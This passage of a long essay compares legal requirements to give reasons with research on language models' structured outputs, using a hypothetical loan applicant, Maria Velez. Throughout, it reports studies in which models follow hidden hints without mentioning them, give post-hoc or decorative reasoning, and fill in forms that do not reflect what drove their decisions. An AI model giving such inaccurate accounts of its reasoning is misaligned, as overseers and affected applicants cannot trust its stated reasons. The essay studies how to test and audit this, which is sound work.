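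Mehta also told some models that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning. The share of trials in which they mentioned the hint rose only from 20.7 to 21.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Stronger warnings, including one saying that responses with hidden influences would be flagged, helped a little. A lender probably can't get accurate reasons just by telling a model that someone will read them.

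In all these experiments, the models could mention the hint, but a model that must choose from a closed list of reasons can't mention anything the list omits. If a note from the branch manager sways the model against Velez, the form has no entry for the note, even if the model would have mentioned it in free text.

### False reasons can still limit decisions

Many lawyers would accept much of this evidence and still reject the sceptics' conclusion. They reply that a reason can be a false account of what caused a decision and still have limited which decisions were possible.

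Suppose an officer wants to refuse 100 applicants because she dislikes their accents. The form requires a reason from the list and evidence from the file. For 80 of them, including Velez, she finds missed payments, high debts or a short time in a job. The other 20 have steady work, low debts and clean records, so she could refuse them only by inventing evidence. If she isn't willing to do that, she grants them loans she would otherwise have refused. An accuracy test would show that none of the 80 refusal forms names the real cause, but comparing decisions with and without the form would show that it had helped 20 people.

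The reply is to reject the third premise, that acceptable reasons are almost always available for either result. The realists themselves had doubts about it. Hutcheson wrote that a judge must at least appear reasonable and will feel uncomfortable without a legal category that seems to support the result. Frank thought that people usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises, but that a sane person who can't find acceptable ones will give up the conclusion and try another. Guthrie and colleagues cite a later scholar's judgment that the most convincing realists thought the reasoning required in opinions "substantially constrained judges". They theorize that judges mostly decide by intuition but sometimes override it by deliberating, and they discuss opinion writing and checklists as ways to get judges to override it more often.

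A form limits decisions less when its reasons are loosely worded. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" sets no threshold, so a biased officer could use it against almost anyone with debts. If the lender defined "excessive" as more than 45 percent of income, the reason wouldn't apply to Velez, whose obligations take 44 percent. The officer would then need another reason, and for some applicants she wouldn't find one.

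Experiments with judges offer some support for this. *Judicial Decision Making*, a summary of the research, reports that in Katz and Zamir's experiments on hard cases, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to the formal rules and relied less on their own sense of fairness. It also describes an experiment in which telling judges to interpret a law by the plain meaning of its text significantly reduced the effect of sympathy for one of the parties. A strict list of reasons works similarly, since it rules out some of the arguments that a sympathetic judge might otherwise use. Neither result shows that the judges reported their motives accurately.

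The limit may be weaker for a language model. An officer may hesitate to invent a missed payment because she could lose her job. A model faces no such penalty, and the schema doesn't check whether the evidence is true.

Mehta's last experiment suggests that requiring a model to report influences can make its decisions worse. Mehta told some models to look for hints, state what they found and say whether they would follow it. These models mentioned hints in 86 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent under ordinary instructions. But they also followed misleading hints in 53 percent of trials instead of 30, and their accuracy fell from 44 to 28 percent. Mehta didn't match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The instruction also led models to report hints in 68 percent of trials that contained none. If the main result holds, the sceptics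 are wrong that such a requirement doesn't change decisions, but a lender that asked its model to declare every improper influence might get more decisions that depend on one.

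## Does the thinking come before or after the form is filled in?

The sceptics assume that people and models decide first and look for reasons afterwards. A lender can partly control this order with its form. It can ask for the decision on Maria Velez's loan before or after the reasons, or let the officer or model think freely and fill in the form only at the end. If the reasons play no part in the decision, changing the order should make little difference to who gets a loan.

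### Judges who wrote before they decided

Liu varied the order in which Chinese judges decided a case and wrote their reasons. In the case, the law required a poor motorcyclist to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. The website put the decision and the reasons on separate pages. Some judges decided first and explained their decision on the next page, while the others could not open the decision page until they had written their reasons.

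Of the 44 judges who decided first, 14 (32 percent) ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 (65 percent) who wrote first. The average award was 138,402 yuan in the first group and 183,490 yuan in the second. If the order made no difference, a gap this wide in the verdicts would occur about three times in 1,000. But the groups were small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 12 to 54 percentage points.

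Since every judge had to give reasons, the difference must come from when they gave them. The writing itself may not be the cause, though, because judges who wrote first also spent longer with the case before deciding, and in Liu's robbery experiment a one-minute wait reduced bias about as much as writing did. The judges who decided first may not have known they would have to explain themselves, because the request came on the following page. A judge who has to publish an opinion knows this from the start, so the effect of order could be smaller in a real court.

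Liu used only one case for this comparison, so the result can't show whether writing first makes judges more faithful to the rule or simply harder on defendants.

The judges were also an unusual group, with an average age of 32 and nearly all from local courts. They were attending a course on academic writing, and people who sign up to improve their writing may benefit more from writing than most. Liu hesitates to draw policy conclusions until other researchers have repeated the experiments.

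Average confidence was 69 percent among judges who decided first and 56 percent among those who wrote first. Liu suspects that the judges who had already decided talked themselves into believing they were right. It seems at least as likely that writing first raised doubts. In the robbery experiment, judges who gave no reasons were 72 percent confident, so 69 percent doesn't look inflated, though the comparison is rough because the cases were different.

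### Models that answer first

A judge who has to decide on the first page can still think before clicking. A model without hidden reasoning has much less opportunity.

In 2024, Tam and colleagues discovered by accident that a fixed format can lead a model to answer before it reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on the Last Letter puzzles in JSON mode than when a prompt merely asked for JSON. In JSON mode, the model always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it was justifying an answer it had already given. The researchers had wanted the reasoning to come first, but a syntax check would have missed the mistake because the output was valid JSON.

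Answering too early therefore caused part of the drop in scores that had seemed to come from JSON. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer feature that enforces a full schema. On Last Letter, it scored 76 percent in JSON mode, 86 percent with the enforced schema and 83 percent in plain text. On grade-school math, the scores were 87, 92 and 95 percent. A guaranteed order of fields is a likely reason for the improvement over JSON mode, although some of these scores varied by several points between prompts.

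In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, to solve math problems with its reasoning either before or after the answer. When the answer came first, the model lost up to 67 percent of its accuracy and solved only about 23 percent of the grade-school problems. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a prompt that had helped a model reason in structured steps no longer helped when the conclusion had to come first.

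Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which can settle later parts of a text before earlier ones. It starts with a text of all blanks and predicts them all at once. It then keeps its highest-confidence predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts those again. LLaDA lost at most 14 percent of its accuracy when the answer had to come first. On grade-school math, it got about 55 percent right in either order.

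To see why, Yu and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems at four levels of difficulty and recorded at which of 256 steps the model settled on its answer. It took about 10 steps for simple sums and 203 for the hardest formulas. When the researchers forced the same model to fill in its blanks from left to right, it settled on the hardest answers after only 13 steps. Settling later did not always help, since LLaDA got just one of the hardest problems right. A third model, Dream-7B, which works by diffusion but learned from a left-to-right model, lost up to 46 percent.

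For a model like LLaDA, the order of the fields on Velez's form would indicate little about the order in which the model settled them. Nearly all the models lenders could use today write from left to right, so the order of the fields still matters.

### When training removes the advantage

Math problems favor reasoning first because each step depends on the one before. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using questions about pictures. It changed only the order of the answer and the explanation, keeping the prompt and the JSON fields the same.

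In one task, the models had to judge whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or left the matter open. For contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 score of 79 out of 100 when it explained first and 52 when it answered first. (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) The older LLaVA-1.5-7B did better when it answered first, scoring 76 rather than 62. A weak model's explanation can evidently lead it to a wrong answer. Explaining first also produced more answers that didn't fit the format, such as "None of the options provided", so part of these differences may come from scoring.

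Liang and colleagues then trained both models on examples with explanations. On contradictions, Qwen's scores rose to 87 with the explanation first and 88 with the answer first, and LLaVA's rose to 84 and 86. The order now made little difference, possibly because the models had learned to recognize the answer directly. The training explanations for this task were themselves post-hoc, since a model had written them after being given the correct label.

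Liang and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer in both orders. They treat high agreement as a sign that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning, but a model whose answers don't depend on its explanations would also have high agreement. In one picture-matching task, LLaVA's answers matched 98.7 percent of the time and were right 0.8 percent of the time, because it nearly always chose the first picture.

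The order also seems to matter less after training in a legal experiment. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam to two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They varied the order of the answer and the explanation, the layout (JSON, Markdown or a numbered list) and the structure of the explanation. They also trained the models on up to 225 practice questions per subject, written out in the same format as the test, and listed the three most accurate setups for each amount of training. The table counts how many of these had the explanation first:

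| Practice questions per subject | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| 75 or more | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Across all amounts of training, the explanation came first in 13 of Llama 3's 21 best setups and in 6 of Llama 2's. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 benefits from explaining first and suggest that Llama 2 is too limited to do so. The results for different amounts of training complicate this, since explaining first also stops being better for Llama 3 once it has had enough training.

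These counts are weak evidence because they show which setups won but not by how much. With the full training set, Llama 3's best setup put the explanation first and scored 55.7 percent, while the next two put the answer first and scored 55.4. On a 200-question test, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Untrained models also sometimes repeated a sentence until they ran out of tokens, which left no answer if the explanation came first. This makes it more impressive that Llama 3 did better early on with the explanation first.

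The structure of the explanation seemed to matter more than the layout, at least for Llama 3. Law students learn to answer questions by stating the issue, the rule, how the rule applies and the conclusion. Explanations in roughly this form appeared in 16 of Llama 3's 21 best setups but in only 11 of Llama 2's. JSON appeared in 9 and 10 of these setups, respectively, slightly more than the 7 expected if the three layouts were equally good. A form that breaks the reasoning into meaningful steps may therefore help a capable enough model, even in JSON.

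The structured form's last field before the answer asked why the chosen option was correct, so a model had to settle on an option before it reached the field for choosing one. Many real forms share this problem. The lender's form has a similar one, because it lists only reasons for refusal, so even its first line implies the decision.

### Graders that explain their scores

Companies also use language models to grade the work of other models, and the usual advice is to have the grader explain before scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a standard prompt for a step-by-step analysis followed by a score from 1 to 10. Its prompt for comparing two responses, however, requires the grader to output exactly one of three labels.

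A direct test of this advice would have the same grader score the same work twice, once giving the explanation before the score and once after. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) comes close to this. Its graders read explanations of why a system had denied a request, much like the notice Velez would get. In a single reply, they rated whether the reasons were true, whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall. An exact check of the system's rules showed whether changing those facts would have worked.

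The study scored each rating by how often it ranked an explanation that worked above one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Luna's rating of overall quality scored 0.94 when it gave all three ratings together and 0.89 when it rated quality in a separate call. Answering the question about the outcome first seems to have improved its next judgment. That earlier answer was a rating rather than an explanation, so the result supports the usual advice only indirectly. Still, it suggests that the earlier fields of a form can improve a model's later judgments if they contain the right questions. Asking whether the reasons were true was not useful, because all three graders did little better than guessing on that question.

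### Thinking first and formatting later

A model that gives its reasons before its answer is still reasoning inside the form, which can lower accuracy. Researchers have tried several ways to let the model finish thinking before it starts filling in the form.

The simplest is to call the model twice. It first answers in ordinary language, without hearing about the format, and then turns its answer into the required form. Tam and colleagues found that this gave almost the same accuracy as plain text for most models, although Llama 3 8B made some mistakes in the conversion. Lee and colleagues compared the method with hidden reasoning, where the model sees the format request from the start. These are the average changes in accuracy on competition math, in percentage points, for the six open models:

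| Model | Form in one pass | Free answer, then form | Hidden reasoning, then form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

The first two columns of figures compare each result with a free-form answer, and the last column compares it with a free-form answer given after hidden reasoning. Calling the model twice and using hidden reasoning each removed most of the loss in accuracy. Across all subjects and formats, calling the model twice significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and lowered it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. Hidden reasoning had the larger average gain, at 9.2 points against 6.8, but thinking at length also helps models when there is no form to fill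 in.

Calling the model twice sometimes gave better results than its first, free-form answer. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. Copying an answer into a form can't add knowledge, so the model was probably correcting itself on the second call, or stating its choice more clearly for the scoring program. The method also failed once, with Nemotron, which lost 8 points on the science questions when it filled in the form directly and still lost 7 when it answered freely first.

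*Capacity, Not Format* tested a version that needs only one call. The prompt told the model to think in ordinary language and then, after a separator, to write the JSON. The study reports the share of the loss that this recovered:

recovery = (think first − JSON at once) / (free form − JSON at once)

On hard math problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6 percent in free form, 37.4 percent when it wrote JSON immediately, and 56.7 percent when it thought first and then wrote JSON. Thinking first therefore recovered 19.3 of the 22.2 points lost, or 87 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.0, 54.3 and 82.0 percent in the same three conditions, a recovery of 80 percent. GPT-4o scored higher when it thought first than in free form (58.3 percent versus 53.0), so the two-phase instructions probably helped by themselves.

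The delay may have helped less than these percentages suggest. The whole two-phase prompt was 522 characters, less than a third as long as the prompt for writing JSON at once, so it can't have described the same form in the same detail. A shorter schema, or a higher token limit for Haiku, also removed most of the loss without any delay.

Other results in *Capacity, Not Format* also suggest that the delay helps. When the models reasoned in one turn and submitted their answer through a software function in the next, Haiku scored 86 percent, GPT-4o 51 and GPT-4o-mini 59, each within five points of its free-form score. GPT-4o-mini had scored 10 percent when it had to use the function immediately. With hidden reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 126 of 133 competition problems in JSON, compared with 121 without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

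### Switching to the form in mid-text

A model can also reason freely until it writes a particular token, such as an opening brace, after which the software enforces the schema. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Thinking Before Constraining*, using the same tasks as Tam and colleagues. The method added only 10 to 20 tokens to a plain-text answer and about a second of computing time.

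They report gains of up to 27 percentage points over the two-step method of Tam and colleagues. The largest was on medical diagnosis, where Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 23 to 50 percent. Most of that gain came from reading the answers more reliably. In the two-step method, a second model had to pick the diagnosis out of the first model's text and often failed, while the enforced schema made the first model choose a diagnosis from the list. On grade-school math, where the answer is a number and easy to find, Gemma gained less than half a point.

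The method fails when the trigger appears too soon. Small models sometimes wrote a brace in the middle of a calculation, and the software forced them to give a final answer immediately. This happened more often when the prompt showed the JSON format. With four worked examples, Qwen3-8B scored 89 percent on grade-school math under the original prompt and 86 percent under one that asked for the answer in JSON. A lender's model might begin a list of Velez's debts with a brace and have to decide on her loan before adding them up. Nguyen and colleagues suggest switching only when the model signals that it has finished, which avoids the problem but may waste tokens.

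None of these methods helps much when the text in the form must itself be good. When Lee and colleagues had models write documents in LaTeX, hidden reasoning did not remove the loss in quality, and it made the loss worse for some models. GPT-5 nano's loss grew from 4.8 to 7.9 points. Writing freely and then converting the text worked better for most models, and Qwen3-32B's loss shrank from 6.8 points to 0.5. A scratchpad can protect the decision about Velez, but the model still has to write her letter in the required format, so the lender would do better to have it draft the letter in plain text first and then convert it.

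### An account of reasoning done elsewhere

Thinking first protects accuracy because the form has little effect on the thinking. Lee and colleagues measured the share of sentences in hidden reasoning that contained words such as "JSON" or "structure". Depending on the model, the share was 0.6 to 3.0 percent when the prompt required a format and 0.6 to 0.8 percent when it didn't, since such words also appear in ordinary math. Three of the six models showed no increase. Questions that led to long reasoning without a format also tended to do so with one, with a correlation of 0.72.

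This suggests but doesn't prove that the required format barely changes hidden reasoning. A model could approach a problem differently without mentioning JSON. The correlation would also be high if the format had shortened every chain of thought by a fifth, because hard questions would still lead to longer chains than easy ones. The recovery in accuracy is better evidence that the reasoning stays much the same.

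If so, the lender gives something up, because the completed form is probably a post-hoc report, whatever the order of its fields. People may also make up their minds before they start to write. Liu's judges had read the whole case before writing, and some may already have had a hunch. Writing first still changed many of their decisions, perhaps because a person can drop a hunch that turns out to be hard to defend. A model could do the same while filling in a form, but the lender shouldn't assume it will.

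A post-hoc report can still be accurate, especially if the model can see its earlier reasoning and only has to summarize it. Whether it can see that reasoning depends on the method. With a delayed or triggered form, the reasoning comes first in the same text, and an auditor can compare the two. With hidden reasoning, the model can read its scratchpad, but the lender may get only a summary. When Lee and colleagues combined hidden reasoning with a second call, the second call received only the visible answer. In that setup, a factor that appeared only in the scratchpad, such as a remark about Velez's clumsy English, could not reach the form.

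The lender therefore needs to test the reasons separately from the decisions. It can keep the free-form draft and check whether each reason on the form appears there, and whether the form leaves out anything the draft relied on. That would catch copying errors, but not influences missing from the draft. The hint experiments show that such omissions are common, so the lender would still have to vary possible influences secretly.

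The lender may keep some of the benefit of a form by separating its questions from its layout. The first prompt could ask the model, in plain words, to consider Velez's income, debts and payment history and to argue both for and against the loan. The model would produce the JSON later. Even this may hurt its performance, since long prose instructions also lowered some models' scores on hard math, but the questions would come early enough to affect the decision.

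## Does the decision depend on what the form says?

Even when a model writes its reasons first, it may base its decision on Maria Velez's application and not on what it wrote on the form. The editing test can reveal this. Somov and colleagues ran the test on a large scale, using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from what the form says.

In the chemistry-grading task, Qwen-3 8B graded a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The model marked eight rubric items true or false, with one point for each true item. It marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one entry from true to false, the one on whether the student had correctly explained ionization energy, and asked for the grade again. The model answered 6, which was the correct total for the six items still marked true.

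The researchers did not tell the model about the edit. They put the altered rubric at the start of the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and left only the grade for the model to fill in.

Let *m* be the form the model writes, *y* its decision, and *C*(*m*) the decision that the rule gives for that form. After the edit, these become *m*\*, *y*\* and *C*(*m*\*). Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

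F_ID = share of cases where *C*(*m*) = *y*

F_Strong = share of cases where *C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m*\*) = *y*\*

The silicon answer counts toward both scores, because the grade was 7 when the rule gave 7 and 6 when the rule gave 6. If the model had repeated its 7 after the edit, the case would have counted only toward F_ID. The gap between the scores is the share of cases in which the decision matched the form before the edit but not after. If 80 of 100 grades match the rubric at first and 60 of those still match after an edit, the scores are 80 and 60 percent and the gap is 20 points.

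### How often the decision followed the edit

The study covered 12 open models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Hidden reasoning was off. These are the averages for all 12 models, in percent, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Task | Form | Matched before the edit | Matched before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false rubric | 63 | 46 | 18 |
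| Checking claims against evidence | Yes-or-no questions | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| Checking statements against a table | Database-style query | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Predicting a program's output | Line-by-line trace | 46 | 23 | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report a gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, almost the same as these averages. The smaller gap on the table task is misleading because there were fewer matches for the edit to break. The edit broke about a quarter of the matches on that task, close to the 28 percent in chemistry grading, and half of those on the program task.

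Models relied less on the form when they could do the task without it. They judged 82 percent of the claims correctly with no checklist, and filling one in lowered their accuracy to about 60 percent. In chemistry grading, where the rubric's items defined the grade, they were right only 27 percent of the time without the rubric and 28 percent with it. The three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points on this task. But the largest model had the widest gap on the program task, where its answers matched its own traces 74 percent of the time but matched both before and after an edit only 16 percent of the time. It could probably work out the result directly from the code.

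A model can be right to ignore a false entry. Suppose a program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result, which gives 8. If someone changes the 4 in the trace to a 7, the edited trace implies 14, but a model that still answers 8 is right about the program. If an employee accidentally deleted Velez's missed payments from the form, the lender might be glad that the model had looked at the application. But if the employee was correcting an error, the lender would want the model to follow the form.

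Somov and colleagues therefore compared edits that corrected a wrong form with edits that spoiled a right one. A model that relies on the original material should follow corrections more readily, since they agree with it. Most models instead followed the spoiling edits more readily, although the difference was small for claims. This is a bad sign for a lender that expects its staff to catch and fix errors. But the cases that needed correcting were probably harder, since the models had already got the form wrong in all of them.

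Telling the models to follow the form helped only a little. The strongest instruction was to follow the form, described as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. With this instruction, the average F_Strong rose from 46 to 48 percent in grading and from 46 to 51 percent for claims. Qwen-3 32B improved from 50 to 76 percent on claims, while Qwen-3 8B fell from 31 to 21 percent. The largest model got none of the claims right, although guessing between two verdicts should get about half. It had probably stopped answering in a format the scoring program could read, so some apparent failures to follow the form may be scoring failures.

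### When a program makes the decision

A model might also fail the test because it can't add up a rubric correctly. To rule this out, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the completed form to a program, which applied the rule and returned the decision. After an edit, the model only had to pass on the edited form instead of the original. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, though two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points in chemistry grading.

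The researchers attribute much of the original gap to difficulty with the calculation. For the program task, they conclude instead that capable models had bypassed the trace. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the program removes both the need to calculate and the chance to decide without the form. It does show that most models can copy an edited form accurately, which is much easier than reasoning from it.

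Across all 12 models, the accuracy of the decisions also fell, from 49 to 28 percent on the table task, from 40 to 30 on the program task and from 59 to 50 on claims, but it hardly changed in grading. A model that makes its own decision can sometimes get the right answer despite errors in the form, whereas a program carries every error into the decision. Some models may also have failed to call the program properly.

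A lender could do the same by having the model fill in a credit scorecard and a program calculate the result. Any correction by an employee would then take effect, but so would any error that nobody noticed.

### Steps that make no difference

Most loan forms have no fixed rule that turns reasons into a decision, so the lender can't calculate what the decision should be after an edit. It can still remove a reason and see whether anything changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with the written reasoning of 16 models. They split each response into sentences, which they treated as steps, and gave the question back to the model with all the steps except one. They then repeated this for every step:

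necessity = steps whose removal changes the answer / all steps

Necessity is the percentage of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer, so it is 33 percent if two of six steps do. When the models judged whether short reviews were positive or negative, necessity ranged from almost zero for several models, including GPT-5.4, to 88 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when few steps are necessary and reasoning adds little to accuracy.

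Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether a stricter requirement would make the steps matter more. They told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, as a lender might demand a justification for every reason on its form. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent. They conclude that a prompt can't make a model use its reasoning.

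That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and 100 reviews. The model's necessity under ordinary prompts was 10.8 percent in one part of the study and 11.9 percent in another, so a difference of 1.3 points could easily be noise. The longer responses also contained more necessary steps in total, roughly 2.7 on average compared with 1.7. The result shows that the extra text was mostly superfluous, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

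Another prompt asked for the key signs of sentiment one by one, which is closer to a form with separate fields. It raised necessity from 11.9 to 20.6 percent but lowered accuracy from 95 to 76 percent. The answers depended more on the written steps and were wrong more often, as with the program that computed decisions.

Low necessity can also mean that a decision has several good reasons, as when Velez's debts would justify refusal even without her missed payments. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with *k* independent routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1 percent would imply at least 1,000 routes. That doesn't follow, because 1/*k* limits only how high necessity can be. Two reasons that are each sufficient alone bring necessity down to zero.

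Another of their experiments supports the objection. They wrote reviews with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Conflicting cues raised necessity from 3 to 35 percent for Claude Opus, from 8 to 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18 to 30 for GPT-OSS-120B. Low necessity therefore partly reflects how one-sided a case is. A lender would learn more by removing reasons from close cases than from obvious refusals.

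An explanation can also be honest but have little effect on the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) lists three properties of faithful reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if a reader could predict the answer from it, complete if the prompt adds nothing more to that prediction, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Only an experiment can establish necessity, because a written explanation looks the same whether or not the model used it.

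Jia and colleagues tested several measures of these properties on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54 percent. Yet when the researchers blocked the answer from drawing on the reasoning, Qwen's answers shifted less than DeepSeek's. The researchers attribute this mismatch to a flaw in the measure. It may also reflect a real difference between the two properties, since a model can take its answer directly from a hint and still truthfully report doing so.

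### Worksheets and jury questions

Maryland courts have accidentally run a kind of editing test. They use worksheets to calculate a recommended sentence, which the judge doesn't have to follow. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2011), Bushway, Owens and Piehl found calculation errors in about 10 percent of these recommendations. By studying the errors, they could separate the effect of the number on the worksheet from the effect of the case itself.

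For property crimes, Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendation affected the judge's decision, perhaps because judges handle so many of them. For rarer crimes that are more complicated to sentence, the sentence depended more on the recommendation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Similarly, the language models relied less on a form when they could manage without it. An experienced loan officer might overlook a wrong total on Velez's worksheet without any harm, while a new one might refuse her the loan because of it.

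Worksheets can also change sentencing overall. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* reports that introducing guidelines in US states can contribute to shorter sentences and smaller disparities between judges and between racial groups.

Some juries must also work through a form. *Reasoned Verdicts* (Burd and Hans, 2018) describes the process in Spain, where the judge gives nine jurors a list of factual questions. Seven must agree on any fact that counts against the defendant, but five are enough for a fact in the defendant's favor. The jurors also vote on guilt and explain which evidence convinced them. One jury used the number and type of wounds to explain why a stabbing couldn't have been an accident, while another gave "witnesses" as its whole reason for an acquittal.

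The US special verdict ties the result to the form more tightly. The jurors only answer questions of fact, and the judge works out from their answers who wins, much as the program did for the language models. Federal rules allow this in civil cases. According to Sood (2023) in *Reaching a Verdict*, criminal courts have long opposed it because they think it would limit jurors' freedom and disadvantage defendants. When the pediatrician Benjamin Spock was tried for helping young men avoid the draft, the judge asked the jury to answer specific questions as well as give a verdict. In 1969, a federal appeals court warned that there was no easier way to reach a guilty verdict than step by step.

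Jurors sometimes want more structure than the court gives them. At the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of a blood-testing company, one juror made a worksheet, and the jury had it photocopied and used it to check the requirements for each charge. Sood also surveyed more than 1,600 people, including judges, lawyers and members of the public. Prosecutors and judges were the only groups that on average preferred ordinary verdicts in criminal cases, and even they did not expect special verdicts to disadvantage defendants. The survey measures what people expect, so it would take experiments to show whether the form changes verdicts.

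### Do the questions change verdicts?

In 1990, Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler showed mock jurors a video of a defamation trial with roughly balanced evidence. Half gave an ordinary verdict, and half answered the questions of a special verdict. The two groups found for the plaintiff about equally often. The special-verdict group awarded relatively more in compensatory damages and understood the burden of proof better, but was less confident in its decisions. The jurors decided alone, so the experiment can't show how the form would affect a group discussion.

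*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) reports two newer experiments, also using a defamation case, that did find a difference in verdicts. In the first, 267 people read a summary and decided alone, and those who gave an ordinary verdict found for the plaintiff more often than those with a special verdict form. In the second, 292 people deliberated in groups, and the ordinary form again led to more verdicts for the plaintiff. The special form in the second experiment also required reasons, so its questions may not have caused the whole difference.

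One explanation is that a plaintiff who must prove several things can lose on any question. But separate questions could also help a weak case. Suppose a plaintiff must prove three independent facts, and the jurors think each is 70 percent likely. If they take the questions one at a time, they will find each fact more likely than not, and the plaintiff will win. The probability that all three are true is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so jurors who considered the claim as a whole might reject it. The experiments suggest that this advantage didn't decide the outcome in the defamation case, but it might in others.

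*Diverging Decisions?* also describes two experiments by Sood on criminal cases, in which some mock jurors answered questions before giving a verdict. In the first, the questions led to more acquittals but didn't improve the jurors' understanding of the law. In the second, about a mercy killing, mock jurors who gave an ordinary verdict were more likely to convict the defendant of a lesser crime than those who answered the questions first, but only when he was Christian rather than Muslim. The effect of a form can therefore depend on who is being judged. If a lender's form made its officers more lenient only toward applicants they already sympathized with, the average approval rate wouldn't show the difference.

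### Filling in the form backwards

The sceptics' objection applies to these forms too, since jurors can decide who should win and then answer the questions to match. Wiggins and Breckler's experiment gives the objection some support, because with either form the jurors' verdicts were strongly related to their impressions of the plaintiff and the defendant. *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"* (Nepveu, 2003) reports the researchers' suggestion that jurors could easily see what each answer would lead to. Burd and Hans note that even some supporters of special verdicts accept that juries may choose the result first.

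Burd and Hans also cite an experiment by Sood and John Darley that gives more direct evidence that people change their answer to a factual question when punishment depends on it. When participants learned that the law allowed punishment only if an act caused harm, they became more likely to see harm in the same harmless acts.

The editing test can't detect whether a form was filled in to justify a decision already made. Suppose an officer has decided to refuse Velez and enters her debts as "excessive" so that the scorecard will produce a refusal. Changing the entry to "acceptable" would change the result to an approval. The result therefore depends completely on the form, even though the officer chose the entry to fit the earlier decision.

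One remedy is to hide the consequences of each answer. Lawyers have debated this for cases in which an injured person who was mostly at fault receives nothing, so one percentage point can decide whether there is any award. Supporters think jurors who don't know the rule can't adjust the percentage out of sympathy. Opponents say that assigning fault is a moral judgment and that jurors should know its consequences. A lender could easily leave the scoring rule out of a model's prompt, but the model would probably still guess that missed payments count against an applicant.

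The lender could also test for backward answers by changing the stated scoring rule and leaving the application alone. Velez's debts are the same under any rule, so if the model calls them "excessive" only when the rule requires that entry for a refusal, it is choosing the entry to fit the decision.

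## Does anyone test the reasons, and against what?

A lender can check its model by rerunning Maria Velez's application under a different scoring rule, but a court can't rerun an official's decision. It has the written reasons and whatever documents the official kept, and it must choose what to compare the reasons with. The US Supreme Court has worked out its answer mainly in cases about federal agencies.

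### Reasons must come with the decision

In 1937 a utility holding company asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to approve a reorganization. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The final plan would have converted these shares into more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert their shares and allowed them only to surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. The Commission said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

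Courts had established no such principle. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on the agency's experience of how managers can exploit a reorganization. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on that ground, because courts must judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. However, as Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, courts regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons.

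The Commission wrote a new order based on its experience and the statute, and again refused to let the managers profit. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this order, although the Commission had, in the Court's words, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This gives sceptics a strong example of reasons changing while the decision stays the same. But the Commission may have had the better reason in mind from the start and expressed it badly.

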